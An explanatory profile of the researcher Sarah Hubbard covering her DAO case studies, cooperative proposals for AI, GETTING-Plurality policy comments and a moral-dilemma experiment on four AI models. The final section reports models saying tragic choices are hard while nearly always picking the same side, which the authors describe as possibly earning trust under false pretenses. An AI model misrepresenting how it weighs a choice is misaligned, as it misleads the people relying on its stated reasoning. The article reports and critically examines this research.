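# Sarah Hubbard: from software products to technology and democracy at Harvard's Allen Lab

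## From Microsoft and Apple to Harvard

Sarah Hubbard is a technologist and researcher who studies who owns new technology and who gets to govern it. She is Associate Director for Technology and Democracy at the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, a research group at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. She led product teams at Microsoft and Apple before moving into research. Since then she has written about cooperatives and AI, online organizations that run on blockchain software, how AI models handle moral dilemmas, and the digital tools of Massachusetts towns.

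The Allen Lab is named after the political philosopher Danielle Allen, who leads it. It is part of the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation, a Kennedy School center that studies how democracies work and how to improve them. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* entry, the lab aims to strengthen institutions, rebuild trust and reduce partisan hostility. It also works on economic policy under the heading of power-sharing liberalism, Allen's theory that a just society must give all its members a real share in power.

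The Ash Center lists Hubbard, Allen and the senior fellow Allison Stanger as the leaders of the lab's technology program, which tries to get academic work into public policy and industry standards. The program includes GETTING-Plurality, a research network of philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, lawyers and technologists. Hubbard's job also involves some direct policy work. She and Stanger answered a government request for advice on AI policy in *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan*. The lab also builds tools, including one for town budget transparency, which the Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* page lists alongside the lab's research on Massachusetts.

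### Before Harvard

Hubbard studied at the University of Washington, but the biographies in her Harvard publications don't include her degree or the year she received it. While a student, she worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. She helped launch a climate education initiative there and worked on computer science education, including the event where Barack Obama wrote a line of code. That event was in December 2014, so she probably worked at the White House around then.

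She also did research with the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab and co-wrote *Toys That Listen*, a paper about families and internet-connected toys. It appeared in 2017 at CHI, a leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. At Microsoft, she was a program manager on Azure IoT Central, a cloud service for managing connected devices, and worked on Skype and experimental mixed-reality products.

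Less is public about her work at Apple. According to a biography in Hubbard, Trivedi and Sharma (2023), *Case Profiles of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, she led teams at both Microsoft and Apple on products built around AI, machine learning and "intelligent devices". The biography doesn't include product names or dates.

### Two fellowships

After working as a product manager at Microsoft and Apple, Hubbard came to Harvard as a fellow of the Technology and Public Purpose Project at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. The Belfer Center is another of the Kennedy School's research centers. Ash Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, founded the project, and the Belfer Center listed him as the project's faculty director in 2021. (The Ash Center is not named after him.) The project started from the view that neither government regulation nor self-regulation by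 technology companies would be enough alone, and that the right mix depends on trust between government and the companies. It aimed to train technology leaders who could help build that trust.

Hubbard's fellowship very likely began by early autumn 2022. The Ash Center describes her as a former fellow "under Secretary Ash Carter", who died in October 2022, and she and her colleagues began collecting material for their main study that September. She still held the fellowship in July 2023.

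Her second fellowship was with the Justice, Health, and Democracy Initiative at Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics. Allen directed the center from 2015 to 2023 and co-directs the initiative, according to the center's *Danielle Allen* page. The public record does not show whether Hubbard and Allen first worked together through this fellowship. Both took part in DAO Harvard, a three-day conference that the hosts of Hubbard's two fellowships held in April 2023. The Belfer Center's *DAO Harvard* program lists Hubbard as the contact for inquiries. Allen spoke there about an ethical framework for decentralized technology, according to the Belfer Center's *DAO Harvard Conference Recap*, which Hubbard co-wrote.

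GETTING-Plurality also began at the Safra Center, with Allen as its leader. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality* lists "equitable ownership and governance" by digital means as one of its main subjects, which Hubbard was writing about during her fellowship. The Allen Lab existed by November 2023, when The Harvard Crimson (2023) called Allen its director. Hubbard presumably joined the lab after July 2023, because her biography from that month mentions only the fellowships. Her staff listing gives no start date.

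### How a DAO makes a decision

Hubbard's Belfer fellowship focused on decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which are groups that manage shared money or decisions through rules written partly in blockchain software. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can secretly change it. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that acts automatically when its conditions are met, for example by releasing a payment. DAO members usually hold tokens, which usually serve as votes.

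Hubbard was the sole author of *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Policy Considerations in the United States* (2023), which covers the legal and policy side of DAOs. Two months later, in July 2023, Hubbard published the case profiles with Anand Trivedi and Mayank Sharma, two research assistants at the project. The three interviewed 22 contributors to 13 DAOs and read forums, group chats, voting records and blockchain transactions. They cite an estimate of 6,000 DAOs in June 2022, with about $25 billion in their treasuries.

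Most of these organizations make decisions in a similar way. A member posts a proposal on a web forum, and others debate it there and in chat. The proposal then goes to a vote on a service called Snapshot. If it passes and requires a payment, the money comes from a shared digital wallet, which may need several people to approve the payment. Ukraine DAO, which raised money after the Russian invasion of 2022, required three of five keyholders to sign. People do most of the work at most of the steps, so "autonomous" is a loose description.

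Members of MakerDAO, one of the largest of the 13, vote on something close to monetary policy. MakerDAO issues Dai, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar, and pays interest to people who lock their Dai away. When Dai trades above a dollar, members can vote to lower the interest rate. Some holders then withdraw and sell their Dai, which lowers the price. When Dai trades below a dollar, members can raise the rate, which has the opposite effect. In November 2022, a group of members proposed raising the rate from 0.01% to 1%, and 71% of the votes were in favor.

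MakerDAO gives each token one vote, though, so anyone who buys more tokens has more say. Hubbard and colleagues found many DAOs moving away from this rule, often toward quadratic voting, in which the cost in tokens is the square of the number of votes. One vote costs one token, two cost four, and a member with 100 tokens has 10 votes instead of 100. But the same member could regain 100 votes by spreading the tokens over 100 false accounts. CityDAO, which bought 40 acres of Wyoming to govern land collectively, adopted quadratic voting and has also explored ways to prove that each voter is one person.

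### ConstitutionDAO

The most instructive case is ConstitutionDAO, which was formed solely to buy a rare original copy of the US Constitution at Sotheby's in November 2021 and failed. It raised $47 million in seven days from more than 17,000 people, a third of whom had never had a cryptocurrency wallet. Donors could claim one million tokens for each unit they gave of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The tokens would have let holders vote on who should keep the document and how, though they carried no legal share in it. The organizers had not settled how to apportion the votes or how the voting would work.

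After ConstitutionDAO lost the auction, its members had a large sum of money and no agreed way to decide what to do with it. The administrators first announced, without consulting anyone, that refunds would come as a new token that would also govern future projects, although donors had signed up for a single purchase. They later dropped the plan, again without consulting anyone, and went back to ordinary refunds.

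Every transaction on Ethereum carries a fee, known as a gas fee, which rises when the network is busy. Donating and then getting a refund cost each person $120 to $180 in these fees. That was 60 to 90% of the median donation of about $200, and people who had given less could lose everything. Hubbard and colleagues estimate that about half of the donors either lost their whole contribution to fees or ended up holding the token of a disbanded organization.

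ConstitutionDAO was very good at raising money but very bad at making decisions, and the other DAOs profiled had milder versions of the same problem. Ukraine DAO raised over $7 million by auctioning a digital token of the Ukrainian flag. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software and similar public goods, had distributed more than $50 million. Governing was harder, partly because members tired of voting when organizers put too many decisions to them. Many DAOs responded by appointing delegates. Founders and strong personalities kept much of their influence, though no organization chart showed it, and venture capital firms sometimes held enough tokens to swing a vote. Shrinking a DAO was worse than growing one, because members could turn on one another over whose paid work should end. At MakerDAO, teams won budgets, but nobody effectively held them to finishing the work.

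These figures don't show how often DAOs in general fail, because the team chose its 13 cases partly for their influence, maturity and treasury size, and a DAO that collapsed in its first months was unlikely to be included.

 The complaints themselves are more credible, since they came largely from insiders who had little reason to volunteer them.

### Cooperatives with blockchain tools

In June 2023, a month before the case profiles came out, Hubbard and three co-authors made a more ambitious argument about the same organizations. *Toward Equitable Ownership and Governance in the Digital Public Sphere* (Spelliscy, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) proposed that DAO software could help cooperatives compete with the big technology companies. The Belfer Center published it as a report, and an article version followed in 2024. Hubbard's co-authors were Connor Spelliscy, who runs the DAO Research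 Collective; Samuel Vance-Law, a senior researcher there; and Nathan Schneider, a media scholar who has written a book on the cooperative movement. The title page lists Spelliscy first, while the Belfer Center's recommended citation lists Hubbard first. Neither order shows who contributed which idea, so the argument is best credited to all four.

They begin with the failure of attempts to rein in social media companies, which profit from collecting data and have little reason to stop. American antitrust law focuses mainly on financial harm, which is hard to show when the service is free. The four expected AI to make matters worse, because it needs huge amounts of data and computing power and so favors companies that are already large. They propose competition from user-owned platforms.

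Cooperatives already work this way. Each member gets one vote and a share of the earnings based on how much they use the business. The best precedent cited is rural electricity. In the mid-1930s only a tenth of rural Americans had power, and private utilities turned down federal loans to serve them because the profits looked too small. Farmers' cooperatives took the loans and built the lines. But cooperatives have trouble at scale. Nearly two-thirds of electric cooperatives get ballots from fewer than 10% of their members in board elections. Many tell members little about reserves or managers' pay, and most struggle to raise capital.

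Spelliscy and colleagues suggest a tool from the DAO world for each of these problems: new voting systems to raise engagement, a public ledger to counter secrecy, reputation scores to deal with members who break the rules, and perhaps token sales to raise capital. They imagine using these tools on Mastodon, a social network of thousands of independent servers that grew from 300,000 to 2.5 million users in late 2022. Some of its servers are already cooperatives, including Social.coop, which Schneider co-founded. They think a federation of cooperative servers could grow as large as a commercial platform while its users stayed in charge.

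The claim about engagement looks weakest. Low turnout is a problem for cooperatives, but Hubbard's own case profiles describe tired and apathetic voters in DAOs too. Spelliscy and colleagues concede that much of the software was unfinished and that good tools don't guarantee good use.

A harsher objection came from within the cooperative movement. In GEO's *Doubts About "DAO Tooling"* (2024), Josh Davis, a member of Social.coop, argued that nothing useful in the proposal needs a blockchain. When he checked, changing an entry on Ethereum cost at least $2.08 and took about three minutes, whereas changing one in a shared spreadsheet is free and instant. He also argued that a permanent public record of members' conduct would expose what most employers keep confidential, and that selling tokens might break securities law. Social.coop, he added, already used ordinary software to make decisions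 and keep open accounts.

Davis overstates the cost of voting. Most of the profiled DAOs used Snapshot, which keeps votes off the blockchain and charges no gas fee for them. But this supports his main point, because a cooperative can then have the same voting without a blockchain. The ConstitutionDAO refunds are a far more serious example of the problem with fees than his $2.08.

Schneider replied that he shared much of the skepticism. He defended digital tools for cooperatives whose members live in several countries, and he thought existing cooperative finance had left the sector marginal. He wrote that the aim was a shared policy agenda for people who want a more democratic economy, whatever software they use. This position is more modest and easier to defend than the report's list of what DAO tools could do for cooperatives. Esposito (2026), in *Blockchain Governance for Digital Commons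 and Platform Cooperatives*, likewise finds the tools useful for transparency and coordination but not enough to produce fair outcomes.

The policy proposals hold up better than the software. Spelliscy and colleagues wanted clear legal status for DAOs, whose members may be personally liable for what the group does. They also wanted antitrust law to restrain large platforms without punishing small producers who band together. They backed the Capital for Cooperatives Act, a bill that would let cooperatives get loans through the Small Business Administration without the usual personal guarantee. A cooperative with thousands of members has no obvious person to sign one, whether or not it uses a blockchain.

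## Who should own and govern AI

Much of Hubbard's work on AI policy comes out of GETTING-Plurality, the Allen Lab's research network. The name stands for "Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance", and "plurality" refers to the many forms of human intelligence. Members study how to steer new technology so that it supports democracy and other public goods. Hubbard leads the network with Allen and Stanger, according to the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* page on technology. Stanger, a professor of international politics at Middlebury College, co-directed it from February 2024 to January 2026. Hubbard is the contact on both of the network's 2025 submissions to the US government, so she probably coordinates much of its policy work.

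The network's members include the security expert Bruce Schneier, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Glen Weyl, who works at Microsoft Research. The Omidyar and Hewlett foundations, the accounting firm EY and Microsoft have helped fund the network, although much of its work concerns the power of companies like Microsoft. Microsoft's funding doesn't seem to have softened Hubbard's criticism, since she names it as one of three companies that dominate cloud computing.

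### The roadmap paper

The network's broadest statement on AI came out as a preprint in January 2024. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, argued that a society has to decide what technology is for before it can steer it. The preprint has six authors: Allen, Hubbard, Woojin Lim, Stanger, Shlomit Wagman and Kinney Zalesne. They state that they "contributed evenly". The journal version, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), adds a seventh, Omoaholo Omoakhalen. The argument therefore belongs to the group, and its philosophy comes from Allen's 2023 book *Justice by Means of Democracy*. (The preprint also helps to date Hubbard's move to the lab, since it lists her as a senior fellow there.)

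Allen and colleagues start from the claim that technology should advance human flourishing, which they argue requires autonomy. Autonomy has two parts. Negative liberties protect people from interference, for example with their property, speech or beliefs. Positive liberties let people take part in governing, for example by voting or running for office. Everyone lives under rules that other people helped to make, so nobody is fully autonomous without a say in those rules. People also need enough economic security and a real place in the economy to exercise that say. Under power-sharing liberalism, governments should protect all of this, whereas most AI policy concentrates on the negative liberties.

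They therefore argue that existing rules on privacy, transparency and accountability help a government decide what to prevent, but give it little help in deciding what to build. Such rules can also miss harm to institutions. Suppose a court uses software to help decide who gets bail. If the software was trained on racially biased data, its recommendations may be biased too, and discrimination law can deal with that. But judges may also come to rely on the software so heavily that the public stops seeing the court's decisions as legitimate. That could happen even with accurate software, and no single defendant would have an obvious claim.

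Allen and colleagues give governments six tasks:

1. Limit the harm from making AI as well as from using it. Existing agencies would do most of this, and a new regulatory body would coordinate them.
2. Watch for new capabilities and keep them under human control. The new body would license labs whose models might bring such capabilities, and the Department of Energy would invest in public computing power.
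3. Stop criminals and hostile states from misusing AI, partly with tools that show whether a video or image is authentic.
4. Pay for research with public benefits that companies have little reason to fund.
5. Bring more technical and ethical expertise into government. Universities would expect their technical graduates to spend some time in public service.
6. Strengthen democracy itself, through civic education, nonpartisan primaries, and ranked-choice or approval voting.

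The first three are familiar from other AI policy proposals, so most of the distinctive ideas are in the last three. The voting reforms are the least connected to AI. Allen and colleagues argue that AI will make it cheaper to flood a campaign with toxic content, and that ranked-choice voting gives candidates less reason to attack one another. This may be right, but the case for such reforms mostly doesn't depend on AI.

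They also try to settle a long quarrel between people who worry about present harms, such as biased software, and people who worry about future catastrophes. They call the choice a false one because existing agencies can handle the first and a new body can handle the second. That division of work doesn't settle how to split a limited budget or what to do when the two aims conflict. For example, they want a global agreement against unregulated open-source releases of powerful models. Such an agreement might make a catastrophe less likely, but it could also leave small developers more dependent on the big companies.

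### The cooperatives essay

The roadmap paper covers who should regulate AI in much more detail than who should own it. Hubbard took up ownership later in 2024 in *Cooperative Paradigms for Artificial Intelligence*, which she wrote alone for an Allen Lab essay collection. In it, she applied to AI the case for cooperatives that she and three co-authors had already made for social media.

She begins with computing power. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies make. Most of the chips go to a small number of technology companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud market. Even OpenAI and Anthropic had to make deals with these companies, often giving up equity in return. Hubbard's answer is the cooperative cloud, in which users own the computers together. She takes the details from legal scholars Tejas Narechania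 and Ganesh Sitaraman, who proposed two versions. Universities, nonprofits and government would own one for research. Private AI companies would share the other, so that no big platform could raise their prices or take their ideas.

The second problem is that AI companies train their models largely on data from the public internet, and most of the people who wrote it have no say and get no payment. Much of this material is also poor, which is a problem for the companies. Hubbard's example is Google, which got bad answers after it acquired data from the discussion site Reddit. (She attributes them to the Bard chatbot, but the article she cites is about AI Overviews, a feature of Google's search engine.) In a data cooperative, people pool their data, decide together who may use it and for what purpose, and share any income. Hubbard also cites a proposal to let the low-paid workers who label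 training data earn part-ownership of the resulting AI.

Hubbard's third subject is control over decisions, and she doubts that companies will govern themselves for the public good. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of large American companies, pledged to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders, but a later investigation found no material change in their behavior. She prefers methods that involve the public. In Belgium, for example, 60 randomly selected citizens discussed AI to inform European policy. She also likes "exit to community", in which a startup's owners transfer it to its users or workers instead of selling it or listing it on the stock market.

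The essay ends with three recommendations. Advocates should concentrate on cloud computing, data and governance, which already have some momentum. New governance schemes should give communities "actual power, enforceable oversight, and an economic stake". Researchers and governments should move quickly, with more experiments and with policies that keep the market competitive.

The second recommendation is the best thing in the essay, but few of Hubbard's own examples satisfy it. The Belgian citizens could advise but not decide. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has real power over the company's board, but independent trustees hold that power, not users. Thousands of people contributed to Aya, a multilingual data set and model from the AI company Cohere. Anyone can download both for free, but the contributors have no financial stake, as she acknowledges.

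### How a data cooperative would bargain

An invented example, not one of Hubbard's, shows where a data cooperative's power would come from. Suppose 20,000 delivery drivers record their routes and dashboard video, and a company wants the recordings to train a navigation model. A driver bargaining alone has almost no power, because the company can do without any one person's data. So the drivers form a cooperative and agree to license their recordings only through it.

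The recordings are worth $5 million to the company, which could collect similar ones itself for $3 million. It will therefore pay the cooperative up to $3 million. The cooperative needs at least $400,000 to clean the data and run the organization. Any price in between leaves both sides better off. If they settle on $2 million, $1.6 million is left after costs, or $80 for each driver.

The members can also vote on conditions, such as forbidding the company to pass the data to insurers, requiring it to remove home addresses, or limiting the license to one model. For many drivers, these conditions would matter more than the $80. The conditions need to be in the contract from the start, because it is very hard to remove data from a model after training.

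All of this depends on the company having no cheap alternative. If many of the drivers have already given the same recordings to a delivery app that will sell them for $500,000, the company won't pay the cooperative more than that, and each driver would get at most $5 after costs. Writers and artists are in an even weaker position if companies are allowed to copy their work from the internet for free, so the copyright lawsuits Hubbard mentions could strengthen their bargaining position more than any cooperative could.

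The drivers' video also shows pedestrians, who never joined the cooperative. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, call this the "shared-blanket" problem: data about one person is often data about others too. They see it as a reason to make decisions about data collectively. But the drivers can't consent for the pedestrians by voting, so a cooperative still needs privacy law.

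### Who would own it, and who would pay

Hubbard defines cooperatives as "worker-owned and operated firms", which is wrong for most of her examples. Customers own the outdoor retailer REI. Cranberry growers own Ocean Spray, farmers own Dairy Farmers of America, and news organizations own the Associated Press. She also writes that cooperatives employ nearly 10% of the world's population, but the figure in her source is 10% of employed people.

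The mistake about ownership matters more, because different owners want different things. If an AI company's staff owned it, the public would still have no votes. A data cooperative should belong to the people who supply the data, and a cooperative cloud to the people who use the computers. Hubbard's proposals mostly fit this broader definition, so she could correct the sentence and keep her argument. Superset, her leading example of a data cooperative, is harder to fit because she herself calls it a data trust. In a trust, trustees manage the data for the members' benefit, and the members need not own or run anything. *Data Cooperatives* (2025), a review of the field, treats the two as separate models.

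Money is a more serious difficulty. Hubbard concedes that existing cooperative clouds can't support large-scale AI training and that building alternatives takes a lot of capital. Large investors usually want control and a share of future growth, and a cooperative that gives each member one vote can offer them little of either. Cooperatives raise little money by the technology industry's standards. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that one drivers' cooperative had raised about $300,000, mostly as debt, in a business where rivals had spent years using venture capital to cut prices. Coop Exchange, a firm set up to help cooperatives raise capital, is closing because it could not raise enough itself, according to WhosWho.mt's *Malta-based firm set up to help co-ops raise capital to wind down*.

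Data cooperatives need far less money than a cloud, but funding may also decide whether they last. *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?* (Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong, 2025), a study of six cooperatives, lists it as one of four such factors. Another is dependence on large technology platforms, which these cooperatives exist to reduce.

The strongest argument on the other side is that rural electric cooperatives have already built expensive infrastructure with public loans. A cloud owned by universities would also have richer members than a drivers' cooperative. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *A Silver Buckshot, Not A Silver Bullet* (2024) reports some recent successes: $10 million in funding for Transkribus, a cooperative whose AI reads historical handwriting, and the expansion of the Drivers Cooperative to Minnesota and Colorado. Nicole and colleagues add that cooperatives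 don't have to become large, because many small ones can each serve a community and work together.

That last argument applies to data but not to training the largest models, which takes an enormous amount of computing power in one project. Cooperatives could plausibly own data, build specialized models and share research computers. They are very unlikely to pay for a leading general-purpose model without government money, and a government that provides most of the money will want a say in how the cooperative runs.

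### What became of the examples

Of Hubbard's examples, the Driver's Seat Cooperative has held up worst. Its app collected data on gig workers' hours and earnings, showed them how to earn more, and sold combined data to local governments. Hubbard presented it as proof that data cooperatives can "successfully scale". But the cooperative had probably stopped operating, or nearly so, before her essay came out. Its Platform Co-op Directory entry, last updated in March 2024, describes its work in the past tense and lists ten members, trouble finding funding, and a stage of development called "Reflection and introspection". Project Liberty Institute's *From Theory to Action* describes data cooperatives in general as rare and often limited in scale.

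When Hubbard wrote, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. The change gave users no vote, so it did little by Hubbard's standard.

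The CREATE AI Act would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. The 2023 bill that Hubbard cited did not become law, and its supporters reintroduced it in 2025. GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) urged the National Science Foundation to treat the resource as a first step toward public AI infrastructure.

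### Public AI and the White House plan

Public AI avoids some of the trouble with capital because taxpayers fund it. In *Policy 101*, a short primer for the Allen Lab, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir use the term for computing power, data and models that public bodies provide, own and run. The term also covers regulating private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. They cite ARPANET, the government-funded network that led to the internet, as a precedent. They want the government to hire people who can build and test AI, so that it depends less on contractors. Public ownership risks putting AI under the control of whoever runs the government. They call for political oversight and public participation, but the primer is too short to explain how either would work.

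Public AI was also the network's first request when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. The Ash Center's web page for the comment names Hubbard and Stanger, but the document credits Hubbard, Wagman, Stanger "and others". GETTING-Plurality Research Network (2025) presented publicly owned computing power as a matter of national security and of competition with China. It praised the first Trump administration's AI strategy, described public AI as a complement to private industry, and did not mention Hubbard's cooperatives.

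The network also asked the government to:

- keep the US AI Safety Institute, which worked with companies on testing and standards, and buy technology from several suppliers
- lead an international effort to set AI safety standards, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global rules against money laundering
- keep confidential and personal data out of commercial AI models unless there are proper protections, and keep records of government decisions made with AI
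- prepare for job losses, including with a state and local public works program for displaced workers.

The network was much more cautious about regulation than the roadmap paper had been. Hubbard, Wagman and Stanger had all signed the earlier proposal to license AI labs, but the network asked the government only to "consider whether a regulatory framework is necessary". The three may have been adapting to an administration that disliked regulation, though none of them has explained the change.

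*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, overlaps with the comment in several places. The plan supports the National AI Research Resource but relies on partnerships with technology companies and doesn't propose a public alternative to them. The administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan gives it the job of testing advanced models for national security risks. The plan also supports retraining workers, though not a public works program.

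The differences are larger. The network wanted shared international rules with enforcement, while the White House wanted to export American AI and resist foreign regulation it considered burdensome. The network listed AI-generated misinformation among the main threats to national security, but the White House plan called for removing references to misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. The plan also encouraged companies to release models openly, which the roadmap paper had proposed restricting.

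Agreement between the two is weak evidence of influence, because many others also commented. The White House received about 10,000 comments, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The White House issued three executive orders with the plan, and unlike the plan, they bind federal agencies. The orders dealt with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers, and AI exports, and none was about public ownership.

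The lab's other primer, *Policy 101* by Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard, is about social media. It proposes changing Section 230, the American law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The change would end that protection when a platform's algorithm promotes a harmful post, but keep it for the user's own speech. Stanger had already argued for this with Audrey Tang and Jaron Lanier in 2024, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sunset and Renew* (2024). The primer also calls for rules that would let people take their data and contacts to another service.

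Such rules would help the user-owned platforms that Hubbard favors, since people could join one without losing touch with their friends. But the change in liability could hurt them. A small cooperative that recommends posts to its members could face the same lawsuits as Facebook, with far less money for lawyers, unless the new law exempted it.

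## Testing how AI models handle moral dilemmas

Most of Hubbard's writing on AI builds on other people's evidence, but in April 2025 she ran an experiment with David Kidd and Andrei Stupu. They gave four AI models moral dilemmas that psychologists had written for people, and asked how hard each choice was. On the dilemmas meant to be hardest, the models reported difficulty and then nearly always picked the same side. The researchers concluded in *Crocodile Tears* that the models appear to agonize over choices while following an unstated moral code. The Allen Lab released the working paper in December 2025, and the journal *AI and Ethics* published the study in April 2026.

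The theory came from Stupu, a former fellow at the lab. In his doctoral thesis, *Ethical-Moral Intelligence* (2025), he merged two ideas that scholars had studied separately, ethical intelligence and moral intelligence, and tested the definitions on a panel of experts who had published on these ideas. Kidd, Chief Assessment Scientist at the Safra Center, applies psychological methods to moral thinking, so he probably shaped much of the experiment. Hubbard is the lead author, according to the Ash Center's press release, *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*. The working paper does not specify each author's contribution.

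### Ethical-moral intelligence

Stupu's theory describes people, and it includes qualities such as kindness and forgiveness. The three authors removed everything that depends on having feelings, which left four parts:

- Expertise is knowing about moral issues and being able to argue credibly for a solution.
- Sensitivity is noticing that a situation raises a moral issue, even when the user hasn't asked for moral advice.
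- Coherence is consistency between stated beliefs and actual choices.
- Transparency is openness about the values and reasoning behind an answer.

The experiment was designed to test only sensitivity, and it does so in a fairly easy form. Before making each choice, the models answered questions about how much each option involved sacred values. A model that does well after such a strong hint might still miss the moral issue in an ordinary request, such as one for help with a layoff plan.

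### Taboo, routine and tragic trade-offs

A sacred value, such as human life, is one that people refuse to trade for money or convenience. The test sorts choices by how many sacred values are at stake. In one of its stories, you are the CEO of a global company, and critics have attacked the poor working conditions at its Chinese factory. Your managers have approved a plan to make the factory safer and a second plan, but the budget covers only one.

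If the second plan is to increase production, the choice is a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value (the workers' safety) against a secular one (profit). Most people find this choice easy. If the second plan is to cut pollution from the company's factories, the choice is a tragic trade-off, because both values are sacred and the CEO has to give one up. A routine trade-off involves no sacred values, as when someone chooses between a job with better pay and one with a shorter commute.

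Psychologists at the University of Zurich first gave these dilemmas to students. In the version that Hubbard and colleagues adopted, the students rated difficulty from 1 to 7. Tragic trade-offs averaged 4.64, routine ones 3.77 and taboo ones 3.11. The usual explanation is that people find a decision easier when a single sacred value is at stake, because they can simply follow it, and harder when two sacred values conflict.

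Hubbard and colleagues ran the test 15 times each on GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starting a new conversation each time. Each run included one trade-off of each kind. The tragic one was either the factory dilemma or a choice between protecting a village from floods and paying for vocational training. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to change a hypothesis after seeing the data.

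### What the models did

| Model | Tragic | Taboo | Routine | Runs in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 2.62 | 4.88 | 13 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 2.93 | 5.42 | 5 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 3.60 | 1.60 | 3.80 | 5 of 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 2.06 | 5.61 | 1 of 15 |
| All four | 4.69 | 2.30 | 4.93 | 24 of 60 |

The first three columns of numbers give the average difficulty. The last gives the number of runs in which a model rated the tragic trade-off hardest and the taboo one easiest, as people tend to do. All four models rated taboo trade-offs as easy. The team had also predicted that the models would rate tragic trade-offs as harder than routine ones, but overall they did not. GPT-4o came closest to the human pattern. Claude was furthest from it, because it rated the choice between two jobs as harder than the choice between two sacred values.

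The models' decisions got most of the attention. In taboo trade-offs they chose the sacred value all 60 times. In routine trade-offs they chose the exact midpoint of the scale, favoring neither job, in 31 of 60 runs. In tragic trade-offs they favored worker safety or flood protection in 52 of 60 runs, or 86.67%. They chose the midpoint six times and the other option only twice. (The press release describes all of these as choices for worker safety, but some were about floods.)

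Hubbard and colleagues infer a hidden ranking of values from this contrast. If a model gave two options equal weight, its answers should stay in the middle or vary, as they did with the jobs. Yet the models settled tragic trade-offs almost as uniformly as taboo ones, nearly always leaning toward protecting people from immediate physical danger, while reporting that the choice was hard. In the press release, Hubbard warned that such a model may be earning trust "under false pretenses". The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Hubbard and colleagues suggest that people settle such choices partly by deciding what kind of person they want to be, which an AI model doesn't do.

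The paper also offers a simpler explanation, that the models did not see these dilemmas as tragic. The team could have checked this because the models had rated how sacred each option was, but the working paper doesn't report those ratings. If a model rated safety as far more sacred than clean water, the choice was easy by its own standards, and the odd result would be its high difficulty score. Equal ratings would strengthen the case for a hidden ranking.

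### Is there a hidden ranking?

The paper's two hypotheses were about difficulty and sacred values, not which option the models would choose. The headline result is therefore exploratory and needs more checking than the pre-registration might suggest.

The models' choices were less extreme than the press release implies by calling them "sweeping, decisive". The 86.67% figure counts every answer on the Option 1 side of the midpoint, however slight the preference. The seven-point scale runs from 1, the strongest preference for Option 1, to 7, the strongest preference for Option 2. The average was 1.48 for taboo trade-offs, close to the end of the scale, and 2.65 for tragic trade-offs, a moderate preference. The models agreed on the direction in the tragic trade-offs, but they favored Option 1 much less strongly than when weighing safety against profit.

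The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Hubbard and colleagues write that people choose more or less at random in tragic trade-offs. The Zurich students averaged almost exactly 4 on the factory dilemma, but their answers were spread widely over the scale, so many of them probably had a clear preference and disagreed with one another. An earlier Zurich experiment set worker safety against the jobs of a third of the workforce. The students rated that choice at 5.52 for difficulty, higher than any other in the two experiments, and still leaned toward safety with an average of 2.79. That is nearly the same as the models' 2.65, and there is no reason to think the students were feigning difficulty, since people can find a choice painful and still have a clear preference.

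Each student also answered a given dilemma only once, whereas each model answered 15 times, and repeated runs of one model are not independent in the way that different people's answers are. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings for tragic trade-offs barely varied (their standard deviation was 0.24), so its 15 runs were close to one answer repeated. Such repetition is common in models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts. A person who forgot each conversation would probably repeat themselves too. The 60 runs are therefore better understood as four respondents facing two tragic dilemmas, or about eight observations.

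The order of the options may also have affected the answers. Worker safety and flood protection were always Option 1, and the paper reports no runs with the order reversed. The Zurich psychologists had randomized the order in the experiment that supplied these dilemmas. Other researchers testing AI models were already taking the same precaution, including in *Right vs. Right* (2024), which came out four months before Hubbard's tests. Across all three kinds of trade-off, the models chose an option 143 times, and 138 of those choices were Option 1. Even with the two jobs, where neither side was sacred, they chose Option 1 in 26 of the 29 runs in which they made a choice. They may have preferred better pay, as the Zurich students did in the same dilemma, but the design can't show whether the models favored an option for its content or its position.

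*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o, one of the models Hubbard tested, had no strong preference between two options, it tended to pick "A" even after their order was swapped. Its choice of the first option in these cases reflected indifference rather than a hidden ranking.

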